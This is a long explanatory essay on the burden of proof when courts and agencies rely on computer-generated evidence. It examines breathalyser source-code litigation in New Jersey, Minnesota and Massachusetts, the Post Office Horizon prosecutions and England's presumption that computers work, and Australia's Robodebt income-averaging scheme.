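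The reviews exposed one bug that could change a result. Each breath produces two readings, and if a driver's first two breaths disagree by too much, the machine takes a third, for six readings in all. The program had set aside room for only four, and it corrupted the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest, so the driver's result was too high. Draeger's expert found the error, and its programmer admitted making it. The printout still listed all six readings correctly, so the court let prosecutors use these tests once they had recalculated the result.

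The same programmer then disclosed that the program could raise the fuel-cell result by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared result, to compensate for ageing fuel cells, which read low. Neither software house had noticed this. Although the court thought it scientifically sound, the adjustment undercut Draeger's claim that the two measurements were completely independent, which several witnesses had relied on when they called the machine accurate.

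A setting in the software version then in use mattered more than either discovery, because it allowed readings to differ by twice as much as the court would accept. The court required every reading to fall within 0.005 or 5% of the average, whichever is wider. In its example, a driver has readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. The average is 0.086 and the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091, so the 0.080 falls outside it and the prosecution cannot use the result. Under the old setting, the machine would have reported 0.08, which is enough to convict.

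The court let the Alcotest's results in on conditions:

- Draeger alone may change the software, each printout must show which version produced it, and the state must give detailed public notice of changes.
- Technicians must recalibrate every six months instead of every year.
- The prosecution must hand over twelve calibration and accuracy documents in every case, and the operator must be available to testify.
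- Draeger must offer defence lawyers and their experts training on the machine at a reasonable price.

The court also lowered the minimum breath volume from 1.5 litres to 1.2 for women over 60, because some of them cannot blow 1.5 litres and the police could otherwise charge them with refusing the test.

It is unclear whether the code was worth fighting over. The court saw "considerable force" in the argument that a machine which keeps identifying known samples correctly can be trusted whatever its code looks like. The third-breath bug is a fair counterexample, since testers who feed a machine clean samples may never trigger a third breath. But a defence expert alleged thousands of programming errors, and the court found that only this one could produce a wrong report. The review took ten more days of testimony, on top of four months of earlier hearings.

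Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that defence lawyers went back to court and lost after arguing that New Jersey had never revised the Alcotest's software as ordered. *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, a critique from Seton Hall University's law school, notes that the purchase contract barred even the state from testing the machine by reverse engineering.

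### Minnesota: 4,200 requests and one hearing

Minnesota's courts at first decided requests for source code case by case. MPR News' *Court allows challenge to breathalyzer's reliability* (2009) describes the rule that the state's supreme court adopted, under which a defendant could obtain the code of the Intoxilyzer, the state's breath-test machine, only if he showed that it would help his defence. One man succeeded with written testimony from a Berkeley computer science professor about defects that source code had revealed in voting machines, according to The Legal Examiner. Dale Underdahl failed because he did not explain how the code would help him. The rule screens out speculative requests, but it also requires a driver to know roughly what is wrong with a program he has never seen.

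Judges across the state eventually granted the request in more than 4,200 cases, and the supreme court sent the whole dispute to a single judge. The code ran to over 1,100 printed pages. One of the drivers' experts travelled to Kentucky and had six and a half hours to examine it. The company the drivers hired to lead their review concluded that the machines gave valid measurements. The judge wrote that this cast "a large shadow over the hearing".

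The Minnesota Supreme Court's *In Re* (2012) upheld his rulings over three dissents. The court assumed, without deciding, that a three-step test applied. The state first shows that the test is generally reliable. The driver then brings evidence of a defect that affects the result, and the state must prove that the defect did no harm. The court set the standard for that last step at "more likely than not" and held that the state had met it. Drivers could still challenge how an officer ran their test, but could not raise the same software faults at their own trials. The dissenters feared that this would largely remove the chance to challenge a reading, because the code might still explain why a particular result was wrong, for instance when an officer had left a phone beside the machine.

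*Breath Tests* (Denning, 2013) concludes that the state mostly won. The drivers succeeded only on tests that produced no number. If someone blew very hard, the software raised the volume of breath it required from 1.1 litres to about 1.8 and then reported a "deficient sample", which Minnesota law treats as a refusal. The court ruled that prosecutors could use such a report only with other evidence that the driver, not the software, was responsible.

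One of the drivers' experts also estimated the machine's margin of error at 10% for readings around 0.08, so a driver who reads 0.080 might really be at 0.072. The judge thought policy-makers should decide whether to report margins of error. British police customarily allow for such error when a motorist is doing 34 in a 30 zone, but the Minnesota ruling does not entitle a driver who reads exactly 0.08 to the same allowance.

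### Why a machine is not a witness

The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, which in practice means cross-examining them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the right has covered "testimonial" statements, roughly those that someone makes to provide evidence for a prosecution. A breath-test printout seems to fit that definition, since it can be enough by itself to convict a driver. In *Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court acknowledged that the printout might well be the modern equivalent of testimony but held, as most American courts have, that it is not testimonial.

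Courts have reached that result in different ways. Some reason, as California's court did about red-light photographs, that only a person can make a statement. Others stress that a machine has no discretion and that nobody can pressure it to change its result. The New Jersey court thought neither reason quite sufficient. It relied on the definition of testimony as a report of a past event, given to police questioners to prove a crime. The printout records a present condition, the officer cannot influence the number, and the machine has no purpose, so its result may just as easily clear the driver.

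The last point is true, but cross-examination exposes honest mistakes as well as malice, and a program contains the decisions of the people who wrote it. The fuel-cell correction came out only because a programmer answered questions under oath. The U.S. Supreme Court has been stricter about people who certify a machine's results. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), another drink-driving case, it refused to let prosecutors prove a laboratory's blood-alcohol result through the testimony of an analyst who had not run the test, because the analyst who ran it had certified more than the number, including that he had followed the procedure.

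New Jersey required the operator to be available for questioning but conceded that this would do little to test the reading. The real substitute for that questioning was the statewide hearing. Most courts have also held that calibration and maintenance records, where the largest failures occurred, are not testimonial, so the technicians who maintain the machines rarely have to appear in court.

### 20,667 tests and a thermometer

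To calibrate an Alcotest, a technician heats an alcohol solution to 34°C, about the temperature of breath, and the machine measures the vapour. The solution gives off roughly 7% less alcohol for each degree it is cooler. If it is one degree too cold, the technician unknowingly sets the machine to treat the weaker vapour as full strength. The machine then reads about 7% high, so a driver at 0.075 tests at 0.08.

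New Jersey's procedure for calibrating breath-test machines included a check with an independent thermometer, accurate to national standards. In 2016 prosecutors charged a state police coordinator with skipping that check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. Machines he had calibrated in five counties had tested 20,667 people. In over 13,000 of those cases, the driver had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, according to a 2019 order of the New Jersey Supreme Court.

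Eileen Cassidy pleaded guilty based only on her breath-test reading, then asked to withdraw the plea. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court required the state to prove that Alcotest readings were reliable without an independent thermometer check. The state argued that no other state using the Alcotest required the check, and that ten things would have to go wrong at once to spoil a result. The retired judge who heard the evidence found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. The machine's two other temperature probes were not an independent check, because Draeger both supplied and calibrated them. The court ruled all the readings inadmissible without requiring any driver to show that her own was wrong, and it cleared Cassidy, who had died by then.

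The state had taken about a year to notify the people affected. New Jersey punishes a second offence more heavily, so an old conviction based on a suspect reading could still lengthen a new sentence. The New Jersey Appellate Division (2022) held that the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the earlier conviction did not depend on one of the suspect readings. The state's highest court was still dealing with the case in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024).

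### Massachusetts: 432 missing worksheets

The failure in Massachusetts was larger and involved concealment. The state police's Office of Alcohol Testing began certifying a newer Alcotest model in 2011 but had no written procedure for doing so until September 2014. Its certificates went to court with a sworn statement, so its scientists usually did not have to testify about them. When about 600 drivers challenged the machine together, a judge ordered the office to produce all its calibration worksheets. It handed over 1,976, 11 of which recorded a failed calibration.

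In early 2017 the judge ruled that results from before the written procedure were presumptively unreliable. Prosecutors could still try to prove them reliable case by case, but they had to call the office's scientists as witnesses. After a scientist testified at one such hearing that August, the judge found that the office had not disclosed failed worksheets for the machine in question. Around the same time, the drivers obtained far more worksheets through a freedom-of-information request than the office had given the court.

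The office had withheld 432 worksheets recording failures. With those included, about 18% of the worksheets showed a failed calibration, compared with about 0.6% of those the drivers' lawyers had seen. The supervisor said the failures were irrelevant because no machine went into use until it had passed. The office could reasonably have argued this to a judge, but a machine that fails and then passes on the second try raises questions that the lawyers could not ask without knowing about the failure.

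Lindsey Hallinan admitted drink-driving in 2013 after a reading of 0.23, because her lawyer thought it made the case unwinnable. A judge later refused to let her withdraw the admission. She had never asked for the records in her own case, so she could not connect the government's misconduct to it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023) reversed that decision, and the ruling also covers about 27,000 others tested between June 2011 and April 2019. In these cases, courts must now conclusively presume serious government misconduct, which the state cannot dispute, and must exclude the readings from any new trial.

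WBUR (2023) reported that most of the 27,000 tests had no calibration problem. The remedy therefore helps many drivers who were over the limit. The court accepted this because the alternative was to make each driver pay to prove a fault that the state had hidden. Relief is not automatic, though. According to *Breath Test Litigation Update* (Silvia, 2023), convicted drivers get the presumption if they seek to reopen their cases, but they must also show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known. Hallinan's original sentence had been unlawfully lenient for a second offence, so if she won and was convicted again, she could face a mandatory 30 days in custody. The court let her drop her request if she preferred.

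The court refused to dismiss the cases outright because Massachusetts can also prove that alcohol impaired a driver without any reading. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) followed that reasoning when it rejected a convicted driver's argument that the scandal should automatically overturn his conviction, without his having to show that it had harmed him. He had crashed into a house and admitted drinking, and the record did not show which model of machine had tested him.

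## The Post Office Horizon cases: computers presumed to work

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, calculated how much money each branch should hold. A breath analyser measures something outside the machine, so a technician can test it against vapour of known strength, but checking a Horizon figure meant going back through the system's own records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office used Horizon figures to prosecute hundreds of the people who ran its branches. For nearly all of that time, English law presumed that computers worked.

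### How an accounting system finds money missing

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices, often inside a shop. Horizon recorded every sale, deposit and pension payment at the counter and kept a total of the cash and stock that should be in the branch. At the end of each accounting period the sub-postmaster counted what was really there:

shortfall = what Horizon expected − what the sub-postmaster counted

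A shortfall can result from theft, a mistake at the counter or a fault in the software. If a customer withdraws £200 and the system loses the record, the branch is £200 short, just as it would be if a clerk had stolen the cash. Car owners in Baltimore could see from two photographs that their cars had barely moved, but sub-postmasters had no similar evidence.

Rare faults could still do great harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts twelve times a year and that the software creates a serious false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. The Post Office won roughly 700 convictions over some fifteen years, or fewer than 50 a year. Prosecutors saw only the branches where something had gone wrong, so if all 14 cases ended in conviction, they would make up about 30% of the total. An engineer could still truthfully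 say that the system balanced correctly 99.99% of the time.

The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. The organisation that claimed to have lost the money therefore decided whether to charge the sub-postmaster and which records to hand over.

### Section 69 and the case for repealing it

English law once required a party relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's contents. Under the same provision, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use had made the document inaccurate. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the text.

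The courts required little evidence that a computer was working properly to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a Marks & Spencer store detective's evidence that the tills had been working, because she knew how they operated. Defendants also used the section to raise technical objections. In *DPP v McKeown*, the clock in a breath-test machine was more than an hour slow, and a lower court had excluded the alcohol reading even though the clock did not affect it. The House of Lords restored the conviction in 1997. Lord Hoffmann remarked that nobody needs expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working properly.

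The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal the same year in *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings: Hearsay and Related Topics*. It argued that section 69 did not address data-entry mistakes, the main cause of wrong printouts. Computers had also become so complex that certifying them was increasingly impractical, and someone who received a document from another organisation's computer could say nothing about how that computer worked. The Commission also found the section inconsistent, because it could exclude a printout but admit the opinion of an expert who relied on it.

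The Commission expected that, without section 69, courts would apply an old presumption that mechanical instruments work properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Courts had already applied it to speedometers and traffic lights. A defendant would carry only a burden of production, meaning that once he brought some evidence that the computer might have gone wrong, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had not. The Commission thought that he would not need much evidence. It expected judges to interpret the burden so that no defendant lost merely because he was in no position to produce evidence of a malfunction.

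The rule is reasonable in principle, and less harsh on defendants than the reverse onus on a drunk driver in a parked car, but it depends heavily on judges recognising when a defendant has no means of finding the fault in the computer system.

The presumption also rests on the assumption, which Lord Hoffmann shared, that a broken computer looks broken. That is usually true of a traffic light, but software can fail on rare inputs while everything else runs normally. A former mainframe worker gives an example in the comments on Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*. His system shifted dates by a hundred years, but only when staff processed certain forms on a 29 February that fell on a working day. His team identified the fault in 1996, when a second system rejected the dates, and he suspects it had been there for most of the previous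 thirty years.

The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon across the country.

### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005, and her accounts soon came up short. She suspected her staff of stealing and used her own money and loans from relatives to fill the gap. In January 2008 auditors found the branch about £74,600 short. The Post Office charged her with theft and false accounting. She admitted false accounting, because she had declared cash that was not there, but denied theft.

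In law, the prosecution had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, and Misra had to prove nothing. But its case rested on Horizon's figure and her false entries. The judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence of her taking money, and that the investigators had no CCTV footage, no marked banknotes and nothing incriminating from her home. The Post Office's only evidence that any money was missing came from Horizon. If the jury trusted the system, she had no explanation for the loss, so in practice she had to show that the system might be wrong.

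Misra's expert, the computing specialist Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways a system like Horizon might fail, such as a badly calibrated touch screen registering the wrong key, but he could not show that any of them had happened in West Byfleet. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury heard about one known fault, which had caused trouble at a branch in Falkirk and which Fujitsu said it had fixed. The prosecutor made the same assumption as Lord Hoffmann, arguing to the jury that Misra would have noticed any computer problem from the screen or her printouts.

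The jury found her guilty of theft in October 2010. The judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. She was pregnant.

The Post Office had information directly relevant to the prosecutor's argument. Days before the trial began, its lawyers received a note about a fault in the newest version of Horizon. In some branches, a discrepancy disappeared from the sub-postmaster's accounts but stayed in the Post Office's central ones, so a branch could appear to balance when it did not. The fault affected about 60 branches. Notes of a meeting show that Post Office and Fujitsu staff worried about the effect on court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Nobody told Misra's lawyers. The fault could not have caused her shortfall, because she had lost her branch before the new version came in. But it showed that Horizon could be wrong without the user seeing any sign of it on the screen or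 the printouts.

After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would stop other defendants "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins had known of faults in Horizon and had not told the courts. Misra's lawyers learned of this advice only in 2020. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in April 2021.

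### The 2019 judgment and the 2024 Act

Sub-postmasters finally got the records through *Bates v Post Office*, a group civil claim that 555 of them brought with money from litigation investors. The Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors, but the court obtained it, and experts for both sides went through thousands of entries.

In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. He found that faults had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. He compared the Post Office's faith in the system to insisting that the earth is flat. The claimants had settled for £57.75 million a few days before, but most of it went on legal and funding costs, which no single defendant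 facing a theft charge could have paid.

The convictions took longer to undo. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) the Court of Appeal cleared Misra and 38 others. Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* reports over 900 wrongful convictions, including cases brought by other prosecutors. Because there were so many, and many of those convicted did not want to return to court, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by category. Broadly, it covers people who worked in a post office that used Horizon and were convicted, in cases brought by the Post Office or the public prosecution service, of offences such as theft, fraud or false accounting between 1996 and 2018. Scotland passed its own Act.

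Nobody had to show that Horizon had erred in their branch. Ministers accepted that the Act would also clear some people who had stolen, much as the Massachusetts remedy for hidden calibration failures helps some drivers who were drunk. That seems the right way to distribute errors when the prosecutor's own conduct has made it impossible to tell the guilty from the innocent.

The Act did not cover sub-postmasters prosecuted by the Department for Work and Pensions. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefits fraud, with support from the Post Office. In July 2026 it had still not finished reviewing those cases.

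### The presumption or the missing records?

Many campaigners blame the presumption for the scandal. But Post Office Scandal, a journalist's site that has followed the affair for years, says its author knows of no case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone cited the presumption. If that is right, the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew might by itself explain the convictions.

Misra's trial supports this. She challenged the computer evidence, and the prosecution called a witness to vouch for the system, which is about as much as section 69 would have required. Fujitsu even kept using section 69's wording in its standard witness statements after the repeal, assuring courts that the computer had been operating properly. Such an assurance means little if the company giving it does not disclose the faults it has recorded.

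Similar cases predate the repeal of section 69. In a debate printed in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Lord Beamish told the House of Lords about a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998. In February 2026 she received a letter clearing her name. He also described Capture, a program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. June Tooby, a postmistress in County Durham, told a judge that Capture was wrong and explained why, but he dismissed the idea out of hand.

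Lord Beamish puts the number of Capture cases at fewer than 30. The government has agreed to pay compensation, but according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Post Office chose to oppose the first appeal. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. In June, Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

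Sometimes another rule shifted the burden of proof. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, for about £26,000, and he had no lawyer at the trial. The judge held in 2007 that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove them wrong. The Post Office hardly needed the presumption about computers, since the contract and the signature had already put the burden on him. He lost, and the costs of over £300,000 bankrupted him.

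In *Hamilton* the Court of Appeal said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise, while denying them the records they needed.

Still, the presumption probably made that conduct easier. A prosecutor must disclose material that might undermine its case or help the defence, and what counts as relevant depends on what is in dispute. A sub-postmaster who said only that she could not explain the shortfall had not clearly disputed the computer's reliability. She needed the error log to raise a doubt about Horizon, but she had to raise that doubt before she could get the log. Drivers in Minnesota faced the same problem when they asked for a breath-test machine's source code. The presumption also affected people who never reached trial. Many sub-postmasters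 pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge, and their lawyers had to advise them knowing that the court would want evidence of a fault.

So withholding the records caused most of the harm, and the presumption meant that prosecutors did not routinely have to ask Fujitsu about faults. If that is right, restoring section 69 would achieve little without better access to records. An expert witness makes this point in a comment on the Post Office Scandal site. He recalls the store detective and warns that an organisation can resist disclosure by pleading irrelevance, confidentiality or cost, while a defendant on legal aid may struggle to find an expert at all. His other example is EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that French and Dutch police hacked. The French refused to disclose their methods, and experts on both sides accepted that the data had gaps and inconsistencies.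 English courts still admitted it, and many trials ended in convictions.

### The reform that has not yet happened

Governments of both main parties resisted changing the presumption for the same reason. In April 2024 a Conservative minister, Viscount Camrose, said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could impede prosecutors. That December his Labour successor, Baroness Jones, warned of delays in every type of court. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, replied in the debate of February 2026 that such wide use of computer evidence is a reason not to leave it above the law.

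In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was fit for purpose. It proposed to reform only the treatment of evidence "generated by software", including AI. Its examples were accounting systems such as Horizon, software that detects fraud or plagiarism, and automated reports built from entries on handheld devices. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, video, reports of what police extract from a phone, and breathalyser readouts.

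The breathalyser is in the wrong category, because its software chooses between readings and rounds the result, and in New Jersey it also adjusted one measurement towards another. A better reason to exclude breath machines is that the government already requires them to pass tests before police may use them, which nobody required of Horizon. The ministry's proposal is limited to criminal courts, so it would not have helped Castleton. Nor would it help a student accused on the basis of plagiarism software in a university hearing, although the ministry lists such software among its examples.

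Sorting computer evidence into tiers would be a sensible answer to the ministers' worry about delay, because a shop receipt does not need the same proof as the output of an AI system that nobody can fully explain. It would also create new disputes over which tier a given program belongs in.

By early 2026 the call for evidence had led to no change in the law, and peers tried to change it through the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti first proposed restoring section 69. She withdrew that amendment in February and proposed a more careful one on 10 March. The text, published by Parallel Parliament, would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would have had to give the other side a reasonable opportunity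 to challenge the evidence.

This draft largely met the objection that prosecutors would have to prove every computer worked properly, because courts would admit unchallenged evidence as before. But a defendant still had to know there was something to challenge. Baroness Kidron asked the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system.

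Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for over a decade, left a meeting with the minister believing that she wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. She had also written to him about other countries. He reported that parties in France must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries had continued to function. The comparison suggests that such rules are workable, though it doesn't show how strictly judges there apply them to an ordinary printout. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law without it.

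The work then passed to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, whose judges, lawyers and other members write the rules. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case with computer output, that the computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

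The draft was narrower than the amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which come from the Criminal Justice Act 2003. When a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, section 129 of the Act requires proof that the information was accurate. This could help with wrong data entry, which the Law Commission thought in 1997 was the main problem. It would not help when a program mishandles correct entries, and section 129 expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated.

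Rules probably could not go much further, either. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) records that, at this next meeting, the committee agreed that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption about computers is also a common-law rule. Rules could still require a prosecutor to name the system early, list its known faults and say who holds the logs, which is closer to what Misra lacked.

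The June minutes do not mention computer evidence. The rules the committee signed that day, published as the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), do not mention it either. Most of them came into force on 5 October, and they left the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged, unchanged. The committee had further meetings planned for 24 July and 2 October, but neither is known to have produced a rule on computer evidence. A defendant in England and Wales who disputes a computer's figure still has to bring some evidence that the computer went wrong before the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

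## Robodebt and MiDAS: disproving a debt a computer worked out

The Post Office had to win in court to convict a sub-postmaster, but a benefits agency can decide on its own that a former claimant owes it money. In Australia and Michigan, the agency could also take the money from her tax refund before anyone outside the agency had checked the calculation. Both governments automated this power in the 2010s. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts from tax records. Michigan's MiDAS system, launched in 2013, issued fraud findings against unemployed people. People who did not respond usually lost by default.

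### How averaging created a debt

Australia pays unemployment benefit every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Claimants declare their own earnings, and some declare too little, by mistake or on purpose. To find these cases, the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, had for years compared claimants' declarations with what employers told the tax office.

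Until 2015 a mismatch only started an inquiry. According to the overview of a royal commission's findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those in which an overpayment looked most likely. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact payment details. The plan for Robodebt was to process 866,857 mismatches from three past years, mostly without an officer.

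In the tax data, an employer reported one sum for a period of employment, not the earnings for each fortnight, and did not have to state that period more precisely than the financial year. The software divided the sum evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified benefit rule, she would receive A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

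| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435.

Another woman might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for half of it and declared no income. She really would owe A$5,850, but her employer would report the same A$26,000, so the annual total doesn't show which of the two women owes money. If the first woman's employer had reported her exact dates of employment, the software would have assigned all her earnings to the months before she claimed, and no debt would have appeared. Whether she got a bill therefore depended partly on how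 carefully her employer had filled in a form.

### The letter and the payslips

The department asked each person to explain the difference online. If they gave no explanation, or one the department did not accept, it applied the average and raised the debt.

Many people never saw the request. The department wrote to the postal address or online account it had on record, and some people had left the benefit system years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission concluded that if this pattern continued, 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging. The department went ahead without properly evaluating the pilots.

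Those who did reply needed evidence from up to five years earlier. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want a former boss to learn they had been on welfare. The department also left its compliance section's telephone number off the letters because it wanted people to respond online.

Even a truthful answer could produce a debt. The letter told people to confirm their employer's name and the amount earned. The woman in the example could log in and correctly confirm that she had earned A$26,000 that year. The software would then average the figure as if she had not replied, and nobody had warned her that it would.

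The usual argument that individuals should bear the burden because they know the facts best was weak here. A recipient may have known that she was out of work that winter, but only the department had the legal power to get the proof from her employer. It had used that power routinely under the old system. In January 2017, a Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied.

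### Amato and the missing evidence

Deanna Amato had a robodebt of about A$2,900, and the government had seized her tax refund to pay it. She challenged the debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. In September 2019, while the case was under way, the government recalculated the debt as A$1.48.

Amato carried on with the case. In November the government conceded that averaging the tax data, adding the penalty and taking the refund had all been unlawful, and it agreed to pay her A$92 in interest. Both sides consented to the court's orders, so there was no full hearing. But the court explained that there was "no probative material" before the decision-maker to show that the average matched her actual income, according to a statement quoted in a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

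The Social Security Act based entitlement on what a person earned each fortnight, so that someone who earned nothing in one fortnight would get help in that fortnight. An annual average is not evidence of fortnightly earnings. The department therefore had not met even the burden of production, and a claimant's failure to send payslips could not supply the missing evidence. Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rehears government decisions, had ruled the same way years earlier. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports his finding that people did not have to provide payslips to avoid a debt.

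The penalty had even less support, because it required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income. The department inferred that failure from the debt, which it had inferred from averaged income.

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, questioned averaging in 2018, officials replied that it used the best available evidence and applied only to people who had not taken the opportunity to provide information. But the best available evidence was the employer's records, which the department could have obtained but had stopped requesting.

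Some people caught by the scheme had been overpaid. When the department later recalculated the debts, some came out at least as high as the sum it had already collected. Those debts were still unlawful because of how the department had established them. Requiring evidence can therefore leave some overpayments unrecovered, though the loss is probably modest. The commission thought that the 20,000 strongest cases, which officers already investigated each year, had probably accounted for most of the overpaid money.

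According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Several people died by suicide after receiving debts.

### Winning at the tribunal and changing nothing

Hundreds of thousands of people faced the same legal question. The tribunal had answered it by 2017, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019.

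A ruling by the tribunal's first tier applied to one person's debt. The department wiped out or recalculated that debt and continued with the rest. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, explains that an appeal to the second tier would have made the case and its reasoning public. Carney said the department normally appealed quickly when a tribunal decision threatened a major policy, but it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt had no legal basis. The royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

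The rulings did not reliably reach the department's own officials either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews for people disputing their debts, told the commission that she had never read a significant 2017 tribunal ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 might have ended the deadlock, but officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, concealed legal advice from 2014 that had doubted whether averaging was lawful. The Federal Court judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021 thought a proper response to the tribunal could have avoided the harm. He wrote that the government should have heeded the tribunal's rulings or appealed them to a court, in a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits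 review* now quotes to officials.

### Settlements and accountability

Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of over A$14,000, led a class action that began in November 2019. It settled in 2021 for A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for people whose money the government had taken. Refunds of the debts were separate.

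The royal commission, led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023 and made public thousands of internal documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers did not have in 2021. The documents allowed the lawyers to argue misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. Two members of the class sought to appeal against the settlement, and the government agreed in September 2025 to pay more. Announcing the deal in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral".

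The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the 2015 budget package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion.

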